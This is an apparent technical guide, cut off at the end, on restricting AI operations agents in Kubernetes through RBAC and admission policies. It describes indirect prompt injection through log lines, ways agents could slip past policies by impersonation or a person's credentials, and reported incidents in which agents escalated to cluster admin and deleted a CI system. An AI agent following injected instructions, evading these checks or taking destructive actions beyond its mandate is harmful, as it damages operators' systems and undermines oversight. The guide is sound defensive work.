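# Kubernetes admission policies for workloads created by AI agent service accounts

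## How Kubernetes checks a request, and where admission control fits

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software in containers across a group of machines. The machines, called nodes, and the programs that manage them form a cluster. To run something, an operator usually sends a description of it to a central service, the API server, and other components change the cluster until it matches the description. Deployment tools work through the same API server, and so do AI agents (programs in which a language model reads the state of a system, picks an action and carries it out through tools). Because almost every change to the cluster passes through the API server, an operator can refuse some of an agent's changes there.

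A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers that share a network address and run on the same node. A Deployment describes a pod and says how many copies, or replicas, should exist. A controller (a program that watches stored objects and acts on them) creates the pods and replaces any that die. Namespaces divide a cluster's objects into groups, often one per team or application. Labels are key-value pairs that operators attach to objects to sort and select them. A service account is an identity for a program. Kubernetes manages service accounts itself, but ordinary users' accounts are kept in an outside system and have no object in the cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*.

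In an example cluster, an operations agent runs under the service account `ops-agent` in the namespace `agents`. The agent's full username is `system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent`. It maintains an online shop and may change workloads in the namespace `shop`, which carries the label `example.com/agent-scope=write`. It must not touch the namespace `payments`, which carries the label `example.com/protected=true`. It must also never gain access to the nodes, because whoever controls a node controls every pod on it.

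### One request, from the agent to storage

Suppose the agent tries to create a Deployment named `checkout` with three replicas in `shop`. It sends the API server an HTTP request with the Deployment in the body and a signed token in a header.

The API server first authenticates the request to establish who sent it. If no authentication method accepts the token, the server rejects the request with status 401. Otherwise, it attaches the username above and some groups to the request. For example, every service account in the namespace `agents` belongs to the group `system:serviceaccounts:agents`. The later stages receive little else about the requester, and no record of whether a language model composed the request, who gave the agent its task or what text the model had just read.

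Authorization comes next, and in most clusters this means role-based access control (RBAC). A Role lists verbs, such as get, create and delete, and the kinds of resource to which they apply. A RoleBinding grants the Role to users, groups or service accounts within one namespace. The Role for `ops-agent` could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
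  name: agent-workloads
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "update", "patch"]
```

RBAC rules only grant permissions; according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, there are no "deny" rules. If no rule allows a request, the API server rejects it with status 403. For the agent's request, RBAC compares the username and groups, the verb (create), the resource (Deployments) and the namespace (`shop`) with its rules, and finds a match. It doesn't check the contents of the Deployment, so it would also allow the request if the Deployment specified a privileged pod with the node's filesystem mounted inside it.

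*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to extend Kubernetes authorization, gives several reasons for authorizing requests without examining the object. Some requests carry no object. Decoding a body takes processor time and memory, and an attacker could exhaust both by sending large bodies in requests that had no chance of approval. An authorization decision should also depend only on the request's metadata and the rules in force, so that the same query always gets the same answer. The object is also not final at this point, since later stages may rewrite it. On an update, the API server fetches the stored version only just before the write.

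Admission control inspects the object. Kubernetes defines an admission controller as code that intercepts a request after authentication and authorization but before storage. It receives the same information about the requester as RBAC does, along with the object's contents. A cluster can run several authorizers, and approval from one is normally enough to authorize a request, whereas a single refusal at admission ends it.

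Admission runs in two phases. In the mutating phase, controllers may alter the object. Some controllers are part of the API server, and others are admission webhooks, separate services that the API server calls over the network, one after another in this phase. By then the API server has also filled in default values. For example, if the agent's Deployment gives no replica count, the count becomes 1. Policy authors have to account for these changes because a policy applies to the altered object, which does not show which parts the client wrote. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* gives the example of a pod whose manifest is about a dozen lines long, but which reaches the webhook with volumes, tolerations and resource requests that were not in the manifest.

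The API server also validates the object against the rules for its type and rejects, for example, a Deployment without a pod template. The Kubernetes overview of API access places this check after all the admission controllers, but in the API server's code it runs between the mutating and validating phases. The difference matters mostly in testing. A malformed test manifest fails before any validating policy runs, so its failure doesn't show whether the policy works.

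In the validating phase, controllers can accept or reject the object but not change it. One built-in controller, NamespaceLifecycle, rejects new objects in a namespace that is being deleted. Operators' own rules also run in this phase, and one rule can check the agent's username, the namespace's labels and the pod's settings together. If no controller rejects the Deployment, the API server writes it to etcd, the cluster's database.

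The agent's request ends there, before any pods exist. Controllers, not the agent, then create the pods through new requests under their own service accounts.

### Three replicas or none

RBAC can allow or forbid `ops-agent` to scale Deployments in `shop`, but it cannot let the agent scale `checkout` to 3 while forbidding it to scale `checkout` to 0, which would stop the shop from taking orders. Both requests have the same username, verb, resource, namespace and object name. They differ only in the replica count in the request body, which RBAC does not check.

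An admission rule can test that number. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, uses the same example and publishes a rule for it. The rule applies only to service accounts in a namespace for agents, and it accepts a Deployment if its replica count is above zero or missing. `kubectl scale`, the usual command for changing the count, sends a small Scale object instead of a whole Deployment, and Kubernetes drops the replica field from a Scale object when the value is zero. A rule that accepts a missing count may well allow `kubectl scale --replicas=0` while blocking the same change made by editing the Deployment, so an operator who copies the rule should test both.

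Scaling a workload to zero is not always a mistake. Since v1.37, released in August 2026, the HorizontalPodAutoscaler (the controller that adjusts replica counts to demand) has been able to scale idle workloads to zero without special cluster configuration. According to the release announcement (Kubernetes, 2026), this applies only to workloads that scale on object or external metrics, such as queue length, and each autoscaler must opt in with `minReplicas: 0`. A ban on scaling to zero should therefore apply to the agent but not to the autoscaler. If the agent may also edit autoscalers, the ban has to cover `minReplicas`, or the agent could set that field to 0 and the autoscaler, which has a different identity, could then scale the workload to zero. When demand returns, the autoscaler restores a workload that it scaled to zero itself, but it treats a zero set by anyone else as deliberate,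 so a workload that the agent scales to zero directly does not recover on its own.

Administrators generally grant the agent more permissions in RBAC than it should have, then restrict them at admission. Käldström, who wants to replace this pattern, points out that the policy author must remember to add the restriction and must enforce it before granting the permissions, or the agent will temporarily have too much access. The restriction also doesn't appear in `kubectl auth can-i`, the command that reports what a user may do, so the agent discovers it when a request is refused. Under Käldström's proposal, an authorizer could approve a request subject to conditions, which the API server would check during admission.

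Most clusters will not have this for some time. The proposal aimed for an alpha version in v1.37. In September 2026, with work on v1.38 already under way, Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) featured a pull request that was still adding the mechanism to the API server. The target date for v1.38 is 16 December 2026. Even then, the proposal provides only a foundation for conditional rules in RBAC and leaves the rules to later work.

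### Why the check should not depend on the model

Such limits are unreliable if they exist only in the agent's instructions (for example, "never scale to zero" or "never touch `payments`"), because a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. An attacker who controls one container in `shop` can have it print a log line that reads like an order to delete a Deployment. An agent that opens the log to diagnose a fault may carry out the order with its own valid credentials. This is indirect prompt injection, and Podala Narasimha names annotations, incident tickets and tool descriptions as other places where the text can hide. Even without an attacker, a model can misjudge a situation, or restart the same workload repeatedly because each restart looks like a new fault. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often any of this happens. The argument does not depend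 on frequency, because its premise is that the attacker fully controls the agent's actions after a successful injection, and the question is what the cluster would still refuse. An admission policy still applies in that case, because the API server enforces it on the service account's requests regardless of what produced them, including requests from a thief who has copied the agent's token. For the same reason, a policy that lets `ops-agent` change container images in `shop` will also allow a change prompted by a log line.

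### What admission never receives

The API server passes four operations to admission: CREATE, UPDATE, DELETE and CONNECT. They do not correspond one to one with RBAC's verbs. Both `update` and `patch` arrive as UPDATE, for example. Here is how some common commands look from the position of a policy:

| Command from the agent | Operation | What a policy can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl create` | CREATE | The new object |
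| `kubectl scale`, `kubectl edit` | UPDATE | The new version and the stored one |
| `kubectl delete` | DELETE | The stored object |
| `kubectl exec` | CONNECT | The options of the connection, including the command to start |
| `kubectl get`, `kubectl logs` | None | Nothing |

When an agent deletes certain kinds of resources, the API server processes an UPDATE before the DELETE, according to Kyverno, so a rule on UPDATE may fire. With `kubectl exec`, which runs a command inside an existing pod, a policy can check only the request that opens the connection. If the command is a shell, nothing the agent then types into it goes through admission control.

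The last row of the table matters most, because reads (get, list and watch) bypass admission altogether. No setting changes this, and the API server ignores any webhook configuration that tries to cover them. If RBAC allows `ops-agent` to read Secrets, which hold passwords and keys, no admission policy can stop it from reading them, even when it is following an injected instruction to collect credentials. Preventing those reads requires giving the agent a narrower Role.

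### Three ways to write the rules

The built-in admission controllers do fixed jobs, so rules about a particular agent need something programmable. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy (VAP) is part of Kubernetes and evaluates rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL) inside the API server. It has been stable since v1.30 and is on by default. Gatekeeper usually runs as an admission webhook, with rules written in Rego. It belongs to Open Policy Agent, a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Kyverno, also a CNCF project, usually runs as a webhook too. Its policies are Kubernetes resources written in YAML and, increasingly, CEL.

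Podala Narasimha writes the agent rules as VAPs, but considers Gatekeeper and Kyverno able to express equivalent rules and worth adding if an operator wants their larger policy libraries. VAP is the natural place to start for the rules in this example, which need only the request, the object and the namespace's labels, because it doesn't rely on an extra service that could be down when the agent's request arrives. VAPs used to be stored only in the Kubernetes API, where a user with enough privileges could delete them. Since v1.37, the API server can also load VAPs and webhook configurations from files on disk. This feature is in beta, and policies loaded this way apply from the moment the API server starts.

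## Which rules belong in RBAC and which in admission policy

Before writing any policy, an operator has to list what `ops-agent` must not do and decide which layer will enforce each item. RBAC is the better place for any rule it can express, because the agent cannot use a permission RBAC never granted, even if every admission policy in the cluster is broken. But RBAC has no deny rules, so binding a second Role to the agent later widens its access. An admission policy would still refuse the forbidden request, so the most important rules belong in both layers.

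### What permission to create a Deployment includes

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists the permissions that let a user or service account gain further access. An operations agent can do without most of them, such as permission to approve certificates, but it uses one in its ordinary work, the permission to create pods or objects that manage pods, such as Deployments.

A pod spec can name any Secret in its namespace, and Kubernetes will deliver that Secret to the container as a file or an environment variable without checking that whoever wrote the spec may read it. Suppose RBAC gives `ops-agent` no access to Secrets, but the agent creates a Deployment in `shop` that mounts the Secret `card-processor-key`. Code inside the container can then print the key to a log or send it elsewhere.

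The pod description also names the service account the pod runs as, and by default the container receives a token for that account. If `shop` contains a service account `shop-deployer` that may edit RoleBindings, the agent can create a Deployment that runs as `shop-deployer`, and code in the pod can then edit RoleBindings. Those requests reach the API server as `shop-deployer`, so an admission rule written for `ops-agent` does not apply to them. The agent therefore indirectly holds the API rights of every service account in the namespace. Permission to edit existing Deployments has the same effect, because an edit can replace the pod template (the pod description inside the Deployment).

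Kubernetes advises operators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and use separate namespaces for different levels of trust. In the example, that means moving `shop-deployer`, and any Secret the shop's workloads don't need, out of `shop` before the agent gets its Role.

A pod can also give access to the node it runs on. Containers on a node share its kernel, and the container runtime normally restricts what each can do. A privileged container runs with most of those restrictions off and can use the node's devices, including its disks. A `hostPath` volume mounts a directory from the node's filesystem into the container. With unrestricted access to that filesystem, a process can read other containers' data and use the credentials of the kubelet, the program that runs pods on each node. Both settings are in the pod template, so an admission rule can check them.

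The one exception is a PersistentVolume, a cluster-wide object that describes storage and can also point to a directory on a node. A rule that searches pod templates for `hostPath` won't catch this, because the pod names only a PersistentVolumeClaim, which is a request for storage. Kubernetes recommends that trusted administrators create the volumes and that everyone else use claims, so `ops-agent` should not have permission to create PersistentVolumes.

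### Permissions to withhold altogether

| Permission | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `get`, `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | Read passwords and keys; a list response includes the contents of every Secret |
| `pods/exec` | Run commands in existing pods, using their Secrets and tokens |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issue itself a token for another service account |
| `impersonate` | Send requests as another user |
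| `escalate` and `bind` | Write or bind roles with rights that it does not hold |
| Creating and approving certificate requests | Obtain a login certificate in any name, including a system component's |
| `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on a node |
| `create` on `persistentvolumes` | Reach a node's filesystem through a claim |
| Writes to admission configuration | Weaken the rules, or add a webhook that receives other users' objects |
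| `patch` on `namespaces` | Change the labels that define its own scope |

In this design, tokens, impersonation and certificates are dangerous because they let the agent act under another name, so rules that select requests by the agent's username no longer match. Podala Narasimha excludes `pods/exec`, Secrets, token requests and RBAC objects from an agent's Role, but also suggests letting an agent impersonate the person who gave it the task, under a tightly scoped `impersonate` rule. RBAC would then apply that person's permissions, and the audit log would record both identities. This helps when an agent has more authority than the people instructing it. However, the API server substitutes the impersonated user's name before admission, so the paper's admission policy, which matches the usernames of service accounts in `agents`, would skip those requests. `ops-agent` has one fixed job, so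 it doesn't need impersonation.

Permission to change a namespace's labels is easy to overlook, because a Role that applies only in `shop` can still grant `patch` on the `shop` Namespace object. An operator who writes `resources: ["*"]` to save time may grant that permission by accident, along with access to resource types that nobody has added to the cluster yet.

The case for withholding a permission in RBAC is strongest for `nodes/proxy`. The kubelet has its own HTTPS interface, which monitoring tools use for metrics and which can also run commands in containers. A client with `nodes/proxy` can send commands straight to the kubelet, where admission policies can't block them and the API server's audit log doesn't record them.

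Granting only `get` on `nodes/proxy` still lets an agent run commands, because the kubelet checks only the `get` permission when a command session opens with an HTTP GET request. Kubernetes (2026) calls `nodes/proxy` "effectively a node-level superuser capability" and reports that security researchers demonstrated the problem in early 2026. The narrower kubelet permissions it announces became generally available in v1.36, so an agent that needs node measurements to diagnose a fault can have `get` on `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` instead. Existing Roles that grant `nodes/proxy` remain dangerous after an upgrade, because the kubelet still accepts it as a fallback. Kubernetes also warns that dozens of widely used Helm charts (packages for installing software on a cluster) grant `nodes/proxy` by default. A monitoring tool installed in `shop` could therefore bring a service account with that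 permission within the agent's reach, even if the agent's own Role does not grant it.

### Permissions to grant and then narrow

`ops-agent` needs to create and change Deployments to maintain the shop. Whether a change is useful or dangerous then depends on what the object specifies: whether the pod template is privileged, which service account it names, and how many replicas it requests. Rules about these settings therefore belong in admission policy. Where an operator does not fully trust someone to create safe pods, Kubernetes recommends enforcing the Baseline or Restricted Pod Security Standard, each a published set of limits on pod settings.

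In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system ran code on a data-processing worker, gained access to the node and moved into several clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. Unlike operations agents, they had no legitimate account, but an attacker who controlled an operations agent could also try to get from a pod to its node.

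The disclosure does not explain how the agents got from the worker to the node. If they created a privileged pod or one with a `hostPath` volume, a content rule could have blocked that step. If they broke out of the existing container through a kernel flaw, no admission rule would have stopped them. Hugging Face tightened its admission controls afterwards, among other changes. Earlier in the same campaign, according to the software developer Simon Willison, the agents became cluster administrators by exploiting service accounts with too many permissions. The remedy for that is a narrower Role, because an admission rule about pod settings would not stop an account that can already read credentials or rewrite permissions.

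### What neither layer can judge

Podala Narasimha describes an agent that repeatedly restarts a failing Deployment when the fault is in a database the Deployment depends on. Each restart makes the outage worse. Each is also a valid UPDATE to a Deployment the agent may change, and it looks the same to the API server as a restart that would have fixed the problem. An operator could forbid restarts, but would then lose one of the most common repairs.

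A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy also doesn't keep a count of earlier requests, so it cannot allow three restarts an hour and refuse the fourth. Podala Narasimha handles this outside admission, with a limit on changes per object and a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failures. Kubernetes resource quotas can cap the number of objects in a namespace, which limits an agent that keeps creating objects but not one that keeps changing the same Deployment.

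Human review can supply the missing judgement. HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes how the company came to rely on it. Its author gave Claude Code, a coding agent, `kubectl` access to the production cluster shortly before a flight. By the time the plane's internet connection worked, the agent had deleted the company's system for building and testing software. The author spent half the flight rebuilding it and texting colleagues for the secrets.

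HelixML blames the permission model: "An agent that can kubectl patch can also kubectl delete." That was true of the agent's credential, but `patch` and `delete` are separate verbs in RBAC. HelixML does not say which objects the agent deleted or what command it used. If it deleted them directly, a Role without `delete`, such as the one for `ops-agent`, would have stopped it without an admission policy. A content rule would have been useful if the agent had needed `delete` for another task, such as clearing finished jobs, but had to leave the build system alone. Neither would have prevented an ordinary edit that broke the build system, such as setting a wrong image.

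HelixML then took away the agent's cluster access. The agent now proposes changes in a Git repository, a person approves them, and a tool called Flux applies them. The agent's first job was a one-line change to enlarge a storage volume, then about 91% full, from 8 to 20 GiB. HelixML concedes that review may take too long when a volume is due to fill in 20 minutes. The company also finds the method less useful for unfamiliar faults, where someone has to read logs and inspect running pods.

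### Which threats these rules address

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper places authorization and admission within a defence of seven technical layers. It assumes a fully compromised agent, whether the attacker planted text that the agent reads, ran a malicious tool server or had legitimate access to the agent as a low-privilege user. It also covers model errors that involve no attacker. Its guarantees depend on the Kubernetes control plane, the policy engines and the nodes' kernels being trustworthy, so they do not cover attacks on those components.

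It sorts the dangers into ten classes and rates each layer's contribution as primary, supporting or none. RBAC and admission together form one layer, which it rates as follows:

| Threat | Example | RBAC and admission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A log line tells the agent to delete a workload | Primary |
| Tool misuse | The agent scales a production service to zero | Primary |
| Confused deputy | The agent uses its own broad rights for a user who lacks them | Primary |
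| Tool supply chain | A tool's description changes after approval | Supporting |
| Untrusted code and escape | Generated code exploits the node's kernel | None |
| Data theft | The agent sends secrets to an attacker | None |
| Memory poisoning | Injected text persists into later sessions | None |
| Runaway action | A repair loop restarts a service repeatedly | Supporting |
| Spoofing between agents | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one | None |
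| Untraceable actions | Nobody can link a change to a request | None |

Two of the "none" ratings look too low. In the paper's example of data theft, one defence is that RBAC grants no access to Secrets. The paper's chapter on authorization and admission recommends blocking privileged pods and host mounts because an attacker can use them to get from a compromised pod to the node. The list for `ops-agent` includes both measures. "Supporting" would be a fairer rating, although data can still leave through an approved network connection and a kernel flaw can be exploitable from an ordinary pod.

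The ratings are the author's assessment. The paper reports no attack-success rates and no figures for added delay or cost. It proposes a red-team test but doesn't describe running one. The test would switch off the layers above a control and check that the control stops the harmful action alone. This matters for `ops-agent`, which calls the API server directly. In the paper's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools also checks every argument, but `ops-agent` has no such gateway, so only admission checks the replica count and the pod template.

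### The rule sheet for ops-agent

The Role `agent-workloads` grants access only to Deployments and their scale in `shop`, so it already satisfies the rules below that rely on RBAC alone. The agent may have other permissions, however, through bindings to its account or to groups such as `system:serviceaccounts:agents`. An administrator can check the combined result:

```bash
kubectl auth can-i get secrets -n shop \
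  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
```

Both answers should be "no". The second command needs the `--subresource` flag because `kubectl` would read `nodes/proxy` as a node named "proxy".

| | Rule | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read no Secrets | RBAC | Reads never reach admission. Pod templates can still mount Secrets from `shop`, so keep unneeded ones elsewhere |
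| 2 | Do not run commands in existing pods, use `nodes/proxy` or create PersistentVolumes | RBAC | Each gives access that a rule on pod templates would miss |
| 3 | Take no other identity, and change no RBAC objects, admission configuration or namespace labels | RBAC | With any of these, the agent could escape or rewrite the other rules |
| 4 | Write only in namespaces labelled `example.com/agent-scope=write` | RBAC and admission | The Role covers only `shop`; the admission rule still holds if someone adds a wider binding |
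| 5 | Never delete or change a namespace labelled `example.com/protected=true`, or anything in it | RBAC and admission | `payments` stays protected even if someone gives it the agent-scope label by mistake |
| 6 | Create no pod template with privileged containers, host namespaces or `hostPath` volumes | Admission | These settings lead to the node, and RBAC does not inspect them |
| 7 | Use only approved service accounts in pod templates | Admission | Otherwise the agent gains the rights of every service account in `shop` |
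| 8 | Never scale a Deployment to zero | Admission | RBAC cannot distinguish 0 replicas from 3 |

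## Recognising requests that come from an agent

The content rules for `ops-agent` should not bind everyone. An administrator may have good reason to scale a Deployment to zero during maintenance, for example. A policy therefore has to test who sent each request, and it does so with a block called `userInfo`, which the API server fills in when it authenticates the sender. For `ops-agent`, running in a pod, the block looks roughly like this:

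```yaml
userInfo:
  username: system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
  uid: 7c1f0b52-...
  groups:
  - system:serviceaccounts
  - system:serviceaccounts:agents
  - system:authenticated
  extra:
    authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id: ["JTI=52a9e6d0-..."]
    authentication.kubernetes.io/pod-name: ["ops-agent-0"]
    authentication.kubernetes.io/node-name: ["worker-3"]
```

The first group contains every service account in the cluster. The `uid` belongs to the service account object, so it changes if someone deletes the account and recreates it under the same name. The extra fields come from the token. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, an administrator who notices strange requests can use the credential ID to find when the API server issued that token in the audit log, and who asked for it. `kubectl auth whoami` prints the same block for whatever credentials it runs with, as *implicit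 permissions of a service account in kubernetes* demonstrates for a `default` service account.

Nothing in the block identifies the account as an agent's, so the operator has to rely on a convention. In the example, the convention is that only agents use the `agents` namespace. Podala Narasimha recommends giving each agent its own service account and never using the `default` one, which a pod gets if its spec doesn't specify an account.

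A label such as `created-by=agent` is not a reliable way to recognise an agent's request, because the agent writes the object and can leave the label out. Kubernetes' *KEP-3716* (2023), the proposal that added match conditions to webhooks, warns that exempting objects by label can be a security hole unless something else controls who may set the label.

### Four tests in CEL

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy's resource rules select kinds of object and operations, but not users. Its design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), leaves users and groups to CEL expressions. An operator can pick out agents in four ways:

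| Test | CEL expression |
|---|---|
| Exact username | `request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent'` |
| Username prefix | `request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')` |
| Namespace group | `'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups` |
| Custom RBAC verb | `authorizer.group('policy.example.com').resource('agentrules').check('obey').allowed()` |

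The exact username is the easiest to review because it covers only one account. It suits a limit that only `ops-agent` needs. But a second agent goes unrestricted until someone adds its name, and a misspelling is hard to notice. Kubernetes type-checks the `request` variable, so it catches a wrong field name such as `request.userInfo.usernme`, but it doesn't catch a misspelled account name, which is still a valid string and matches no account.

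Podala Narasimha's policy uses the prefix `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, which covers every account in the `agents` namespace, including those added later. Without the final colon, the test `startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents')` would also match `system:serviceaccount:agents-dev:builder`, an account that developers might use to run build tools in a separate namespace. Namespace names cannot contain colons, so the prefix with the final colon can match only one namespace.

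In a rule that restricts agents, this mistake blocks some of the developers' builds, and they will probably complain. The mistake is more dangerous in a rule that exempts accounts. If a policy exempts usernames that start with `system:serviceaccount:kube-system`, anyone who can create a namespace called `kube-system-tools` and a service account in it gets an account that the policy exempts.

The group test covers the same accounts as the correct prefix and avoids the problem because it compares whole strings. The group name must contain the plural `serviceaccounts`, although usernames contain the singular `serviceaccount`, as the constants in *package serviceaccount* in Kubernetes' source code show. If the group test uses the singular, it never matches and the policy restricts nobody.

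Policies can also use groups to recognise agents that have no service account. If an agent logs in with a client certificate, the API server reads its groups from the certificate's organization fields, so an operator could issue it a certificate for the group `ai-agents`. But a short-lived service account token is safer, because Kubernetes cannot revoke a certificate before it expires.

The last test asks the cluster's authorizers, normally RBAC, whether the requester holds a particular permission. The operator can invent the verb, since RBAC only compares names. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives the example of a verb called `breakglass`, whose holders skip a webhook. For agents, the operator can reverse this and grant the verb to the accounts that the policy should restrict:

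```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: obey-agent-rules
rules:
- apiGroups: ["policy.example.com"]
  resources: ["agentrules"]
  verbs: ["obey"]
```

The policy applies to any account, user or group bound to this role, so adding one doesn't require editing the policy. The binding must be a ClusterRoleBinding because the CEL expression doesn't specify a namespace. This method suits a cluster with agents in many namespaces. However, it takes more computation than a string comparison, and anyone who can delete the binding can exempt the agent from the policy.

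The built-in role `cluster-admin` uses wildcards to grant every verb on every resource, including custom ones, so the agent rules would also apply to the cluster's administrators. If a verb such as `breakglass` exempts its holders from the policy, an agent that someone carelessly makes a cluster administrator would be exempt too, just when the policy matters most.

The group test is the best default for the example cluster. All the agents share one namespace, so the rules apply to a new agent as soon as it has an account there.

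### Where to put the test

The test can go in `matchConditions` or in a validation. Match conditions decide whether a policy applies to a request at all, so this fragment exempts everyone except the agents:

```yaml
matchConditions:
- name: only-agents
  expression: "'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups"
validations:
- expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
  message: "agents may not delete workloads"
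```

Every match condition must be true, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, or the API server skips the policy. An operator who lists two agents as two separate conditions therefore gets a policy that never applies, because no request has two usernames. Both names belong in one expression, such as `request.userInfo.username in ['...', '...']`. A mistake like this is easy to miss. *KEP-3716* notes that the API server does not normally log or audit a request that a match condition excludes from a webhook. (A condition that fails with an error is a different case, which the failure policy governs.)

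A validation decides whether to accept the request, so a requester test there can express "anyone except these". Suppose a namespace called `platform` holds the company's deployment pipeline. A policy whose binding covers only `payments` could contain this validation:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    !('system:serviceaccounts' in request.userInfo.groups) ||
    'system:serviceaccounts:kube-system' in request.userInfo.groups ||
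    'system:serviceaccounts:platform' in request.userInfo.groups
  message: "this service account may not change payments"
```

The first line lets through every requester that is not a service account, such as a person or a node. The other two let through Kubernetes' own controllers and the pipeline. The validation refuses all other service accounts, including any nobody knew about. A negated match condition could also exempt the allowed accounts, but from every validation in the policy. Here the exemption covers only one validation, so the policy can include others that apply to everyone.

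### Naming the agents or naming everyone else

A rule that names agents can only restrict agents the operator knows about. If a team installs a troubleshooting assistant in its own namespace and the installer creates an account called `assistant` there, no policy that tests for `agents` applies to it. The same happens if someone runs `ops-agent` under an account left over from a deployment script.

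A rule that binds everyone except listed accounts catches both, but it can stop the cluster working. The kubelet on each node reports pod status, controllers create pods and the autoscaler changes replica counts. If the list leaves out one of them, the API server refuses its writes as well. Such lists can grow long. An error message in the Kyverno bug report *Set a default value for the user info in CEL* includes a policy expression that names `system:addon-manager`, the controllers for cron jobs, daemon sets, deployments, jobs and replica sets, and more. Anyone who installs a new controller may have to extend a list like that.

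The validation for `payments` restricts only service accounts and exempts whole groups, which keeps its list short. Kubelets pass because they are not service accounts. The controllers usually run under accounts in `kube-system`, which are exempt, though some clusters run them all as the single user `system:kube-controller-manager`, which also passes. The drawback is that the rule does not restrict any account in `kube-system` or any person.

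The two kinds of rule suit different items on the rule sheet. The ban on scaling to zero should name the agents, so that it doesn't block the autoscaler or the administrators. The rule protecting `payments` can apply to all service accounts except a few, since few need access to it. Neither kind covers the pods that controllers create from the agent's Deployments, because those requests carry the controllers' names, so these pods need a separate rule.

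### An agent using a person's credentials

All of these tests work only if the agent sends requests under its own name. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may instead run `kubectl` with the developer's kubeconfig, the file that holds the cluster's address and the developer's credentials. The API server then authenticates the agent as `jane@example.com`, with Jane's usual groups. No CEL expression can distinguish the agent's requests from Jane's own, so the validation for `payments` allows them all.

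The remedy is to give the agent its own credentials. Service account tokens also work outside the cluster, so an administrator can issue a short-lived one for the laptop:

```bash
kubectl create token ops-agent -n agents --duration=1h
```

The agent should then run in a container or under a separate login that cannot read Jane's kubeconfig. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make it switch back to her credentials. Configuring Jane's kubeconfig to impersonate `ops-agent` on every request is weaker because the agent could leave out the impersonation and act as Jane.

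### Several agents behind one tool server

In Podala Narasimha's reference design, agents have no network route to the API server. They call tool servers, which hold the cluster credentials and make the requests. If a deployment agent and a reporting agent share a tool server, their requests reach admission under the same account. No policy can then allow a change from the deployment agent and refuse it from the reporting agent, and the account needs every permission that either agent uses.

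Podala Narasimha gives each class of tool server its own service account, so a read-only server has a different account from one that can change Deployments. If two agents need different write rules, each needs its own instance of the server with its own account. The policy's test must also match those accounts. The paper's sample policy, for example, would miss a tool server running in a namespace called `tools`.

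Alternatively, the tool server can impersonate the calling agent's service account, and the admission request will again name `ops-agent`. The policy then relies on the server to identify its callers correctly and to send the right name.

### Impersonation

Impersonation hides an agent from these tests, because admission control receives only the impersonated user's identity. The client names that user in HTTP headers. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the API server checks that the real sender is allowed to impersonate the user before it replaces the sender's identity with the user's.

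Admission control is unlikely to receive the impersonator's name soon. *KEP-5284* (2025), which redesigned Kubernetes' impersonation permissions, explicitly rules out adding the impersonator to the user information that admission and other later stages receive.

When an agent has to act for particular people, the older `impersonate` verb can limit which users it impersonates, but the agent can then do anything those users can do. Constrained impersonation, in beta and on by default since Kubernetes v1.36, partly addresses this by requiring two permissions. The agent needs `impersonate:user-info` for the user, and a verb such as `impersonate-on:user-info:patch` for the action on a kind of resource, which the operator can limit to one namespace. The impersonated user must also have permission for the action.

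The agent must not also hold the old verb, because the API server falls back to it when the new checks fail. The permissions also combine, so an agent that may impersonate Jane to patch Deployments and Ahmed to create Jobs may take either action as either person, provided that person has permission for it. The new verbs still don't restrict an object's content, so the agent could get past the ban on scaling to zero by impersonating Jane.

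Group names can close that gap. The API server does not look up an impersonated person's usual groups. It takes them from the headers, and the agent needs permission for each one. In the proposal's sample audit event, a user impersonated without any group headers belongs only to `system:authenticated`. An operator can therefore create a group called `via-agent`, give it the rights that delegated work in `shop` requires, and let the agent impersonate that group and no other. The policy's match condition then covers both routes:

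```yaml
matchConditions:
- name: agents-and-delegates
  expression: >-
    'system:serviceaccounts:agents' in request.userInfo.groups ||
    'via-agent' in request.userInfo.groups
```

If the agent omits the `via-agent` group to avoid the policy, it also loses that group's rights. This holds only if RBAC grants Jane's own rights through her groups, because any binding that names `jane@example.com` directly still works without `via-agent`, and the policy would not identify the request as an agent's.

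## Pods that controllers and deployment tools create for the agent

A test on the agent's username or group applies only to requests that the agent sends itself, and an operations agent rarely creates a pod directly. When `ops-agent` creates the Deployment `checkout` in `shop`, the Deployment controller creates a ReplicaSet (an object that keeps a set number of identical pods running), and the ReplicaSet controller creates the pods. If code in a pod then calls the API server, it uses the service account that the pod template names. On most clusters, admission receives a different username at each step:

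| Request | Username |
|---|---|
| Create the Deployment | `system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent` |
| Create the ReplicaSet | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:deployment-controller` |
| Create each pod | `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:replicaset-controller` |
| Calls from inside a pod | `system:serviceaccount:shop:` plus the account's name |

Deleting a namespace has a similar effect, because a controller deletes the contents.

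Suppose an operator wants to stop agents from creating privileged pods and writes a policy that begins like this:

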